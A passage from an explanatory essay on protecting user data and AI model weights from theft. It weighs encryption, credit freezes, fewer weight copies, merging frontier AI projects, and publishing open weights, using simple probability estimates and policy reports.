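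Both methods leave something for a thief to target. Whoever stores the keys or the linking lists for hundreds of companies has a small file that opens all their data, much as Salesloft did. An intruder may also not need the keys, because a company's software has to decrypt records for its staff and may do the same for someone who logs in with a stolen password.

An AI company's model usually has to read a prompt to answer it, but the company could encrypt old chats with a key that only the user holds. This would make the archive much less valuable to a thief. However, the company could no longer search those chats for abuse or train on them, and a user who lost the key would lose the chats.

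A credit freeze makes stolen data less valuable by making it harder to borrow in the victim's name. Freezes may also protect people who don't use them, by shrinking the prize so that the hacker tries less hard. For example, if the prize is 2 and the resistance is 1, the hacker succeeds half the time. If enough people freeze their files to cut the prize to 1.5, the hacker succeeds a third of the time.

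Freezes would have that effect only if they were common, and people must lift them before applying for credit. They also don't prevent false tax returns, which some of Hieu Minh Ngo's customers allegedly filed, and they don't make the data less useful to a foreign intelligence service.

A broader version of this idea is to stop treating personal facts as proof of identity. Igor Baikalov of the security company Securonix told SC Media that companies that use personal information to open or access accounts should add stricter checks. If a Social Security number and date of birth were no longer enough to open or access an account, a criminal would gain little by stealing 148 million of them. A single company can't do this, because the value of its records depends on what every other bank and agency accepts.

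### Why weights are different

Weights can't be divided the way customer records can. In principle, eight companies could each hold an eighth of a model, and a thief would need all eight parts. If each part had an independent 50 percent chance of theft, the chance of losing the whole model would be 0.4 percent. But the parts would have to exchange results for every token the model generated, so the companies would need fast, permanent connections between their machines. The service would probably be slower, and an intruder might also use those connections.

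Having eight developers doesn't split the target, because each has a complete model. If the models are about equally good, a thief would gain nearly as much from any one of the eight as from a sole developer, and needs to succeed only once.

For the same reason, fewer copies are generally safer. If each site with a copy has a 2 percent chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 33 percent with 20 sites and 4 percent with two. RAND recommends moving all copies to a limited number of monitored systems as early as SL2, and warns that one poorly protected copy can undo the protection of the others.

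If a company with customers around the world kept copies at only two sites, replies would take longer to reach some users, and a fire or power cut could stop half the service.

### Should frontier projects merge into one?

Some American policy proposals would replace competing AI companies with a single national project, and security is one of the main arguments for them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that private companies may be unable to stop a state from stealing weights without government help. It also cites a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer.

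If that claim is true, it also counts against merging, because a spy who now works for one company could end up inside a project that holds everyone's research. The spy might go undetected even under government secrecy, since Soviet agents worked inside the original Manhattan Project.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, concludes that merging Western AGI projects would have an unclear effect on theft. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them with and probably the best security the government can offer. But it would also give China a stronger motive to steal and might provoke serious attacks sooner, before the project's defences were ready. If the government hired many more people to beat China, attackers could have more ways in than they did with separate companies.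 Forethought leans against merging mainly because one project would concentrate too much power.

In the online discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, one commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If a single project has a 50 percent chance of losing its weights and three projects have a 33 percent chance each, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of the three will lose them. The authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and that the government could probably provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects.

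Brolley and colleagues' formula helps explain why the question is hard to settle. Suppose three developers each have a resistance of $100 million and a model worth $200 million to a thief, so an attack on any of them succeeds half the time. A merger triples the resistance to $300 million. If it also lengthens the project's lead over free models from three months to twelve, the earlier estimates suggest the model's value to a thief would roughly quadruple, to $800 million.

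| Who attacks | Three developers | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| One state, which attacks a single target | 50% | 62.5% |
| Three thieves, one at each developer, or one thief at the merged project | 87.5% | 62.5% |

The merger makes things worse when the attacker is a single determined state but could help when the thieves are scattered. The second comparison assumes that two of the three thieves give up when the developers merge, perhaps because they can't overcome the higher resistance. Forethought similarly expects merging to do more to stop weights from spreading widely than to stop China from getting them.

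The result depends on how much the prize grows. If it only doubled, to $400 million, a state's chance of success would fall to 25 percent, and the merger would be safer in both cases. A merger that gave the project no extra lead might not increase the prize at all, since a model is worth about the same to a thief no matter who built it. But China could conclude from the decision to merge that AI is the most important technology to steal.

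Sharing some of the benefits might reduce that motive, because a country gains less from stealing a model it can already use. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that countries outside such a project should benefit enough from it to have less reason to steal the weights. But an intelligence service that wants to use the model in secret would probably still want its own copy.

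### Giving the prize away

A developer can end the incentive to steal a model by publishing its weights. RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value, and says the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

Publishing a model makes sense as a response to the risk of theft if the main harm would be lost revenue that the developer is willing to forgo. It makes much less sense if the fear is misuse. If a closed model has a 10 percent chance of being stolen and posted online, publishing it raises the chance that it becomes publicly available from 10 percent to 100 percent.

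Open-weight release is also irreversible, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), because the developer can't recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) expects technical safeguards on such models to resist tampering only to some degree. Bengio and colleagues warn that a stolen model might spread without any safeguards, whereas a developer who releases a model deliberately can test it and add them first.

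The harm a release adds depends on what people can already get. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the added risk is minimal if a model only repeats abilities that are cheap and available elsewhere, and models that surpass the best closed models need the most intensive checks. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. Other developers' open-weight models did about as well, so the release probably added little risk. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next one, so a series of small additions could add up to a large one.

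One developer's release can also make other companies' weights less worth stealing. In the earlier estimate, stealing a model with a three-month lead over free models saved a rival about $125 million in training costs. If someone published a model only one month behind the leaders, the saving would fall to about $42 million. If each leading developer had a resistance of $100 million, no rival would then profit from attacking any of them.

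Publishing a model would not protect users' chats or the much more capable models that developers keep for internal use. To make those internal models not worth stealing, a developer would have to publish one nearly as capable, which could be as dangerous as the theft it was meant to prevent.
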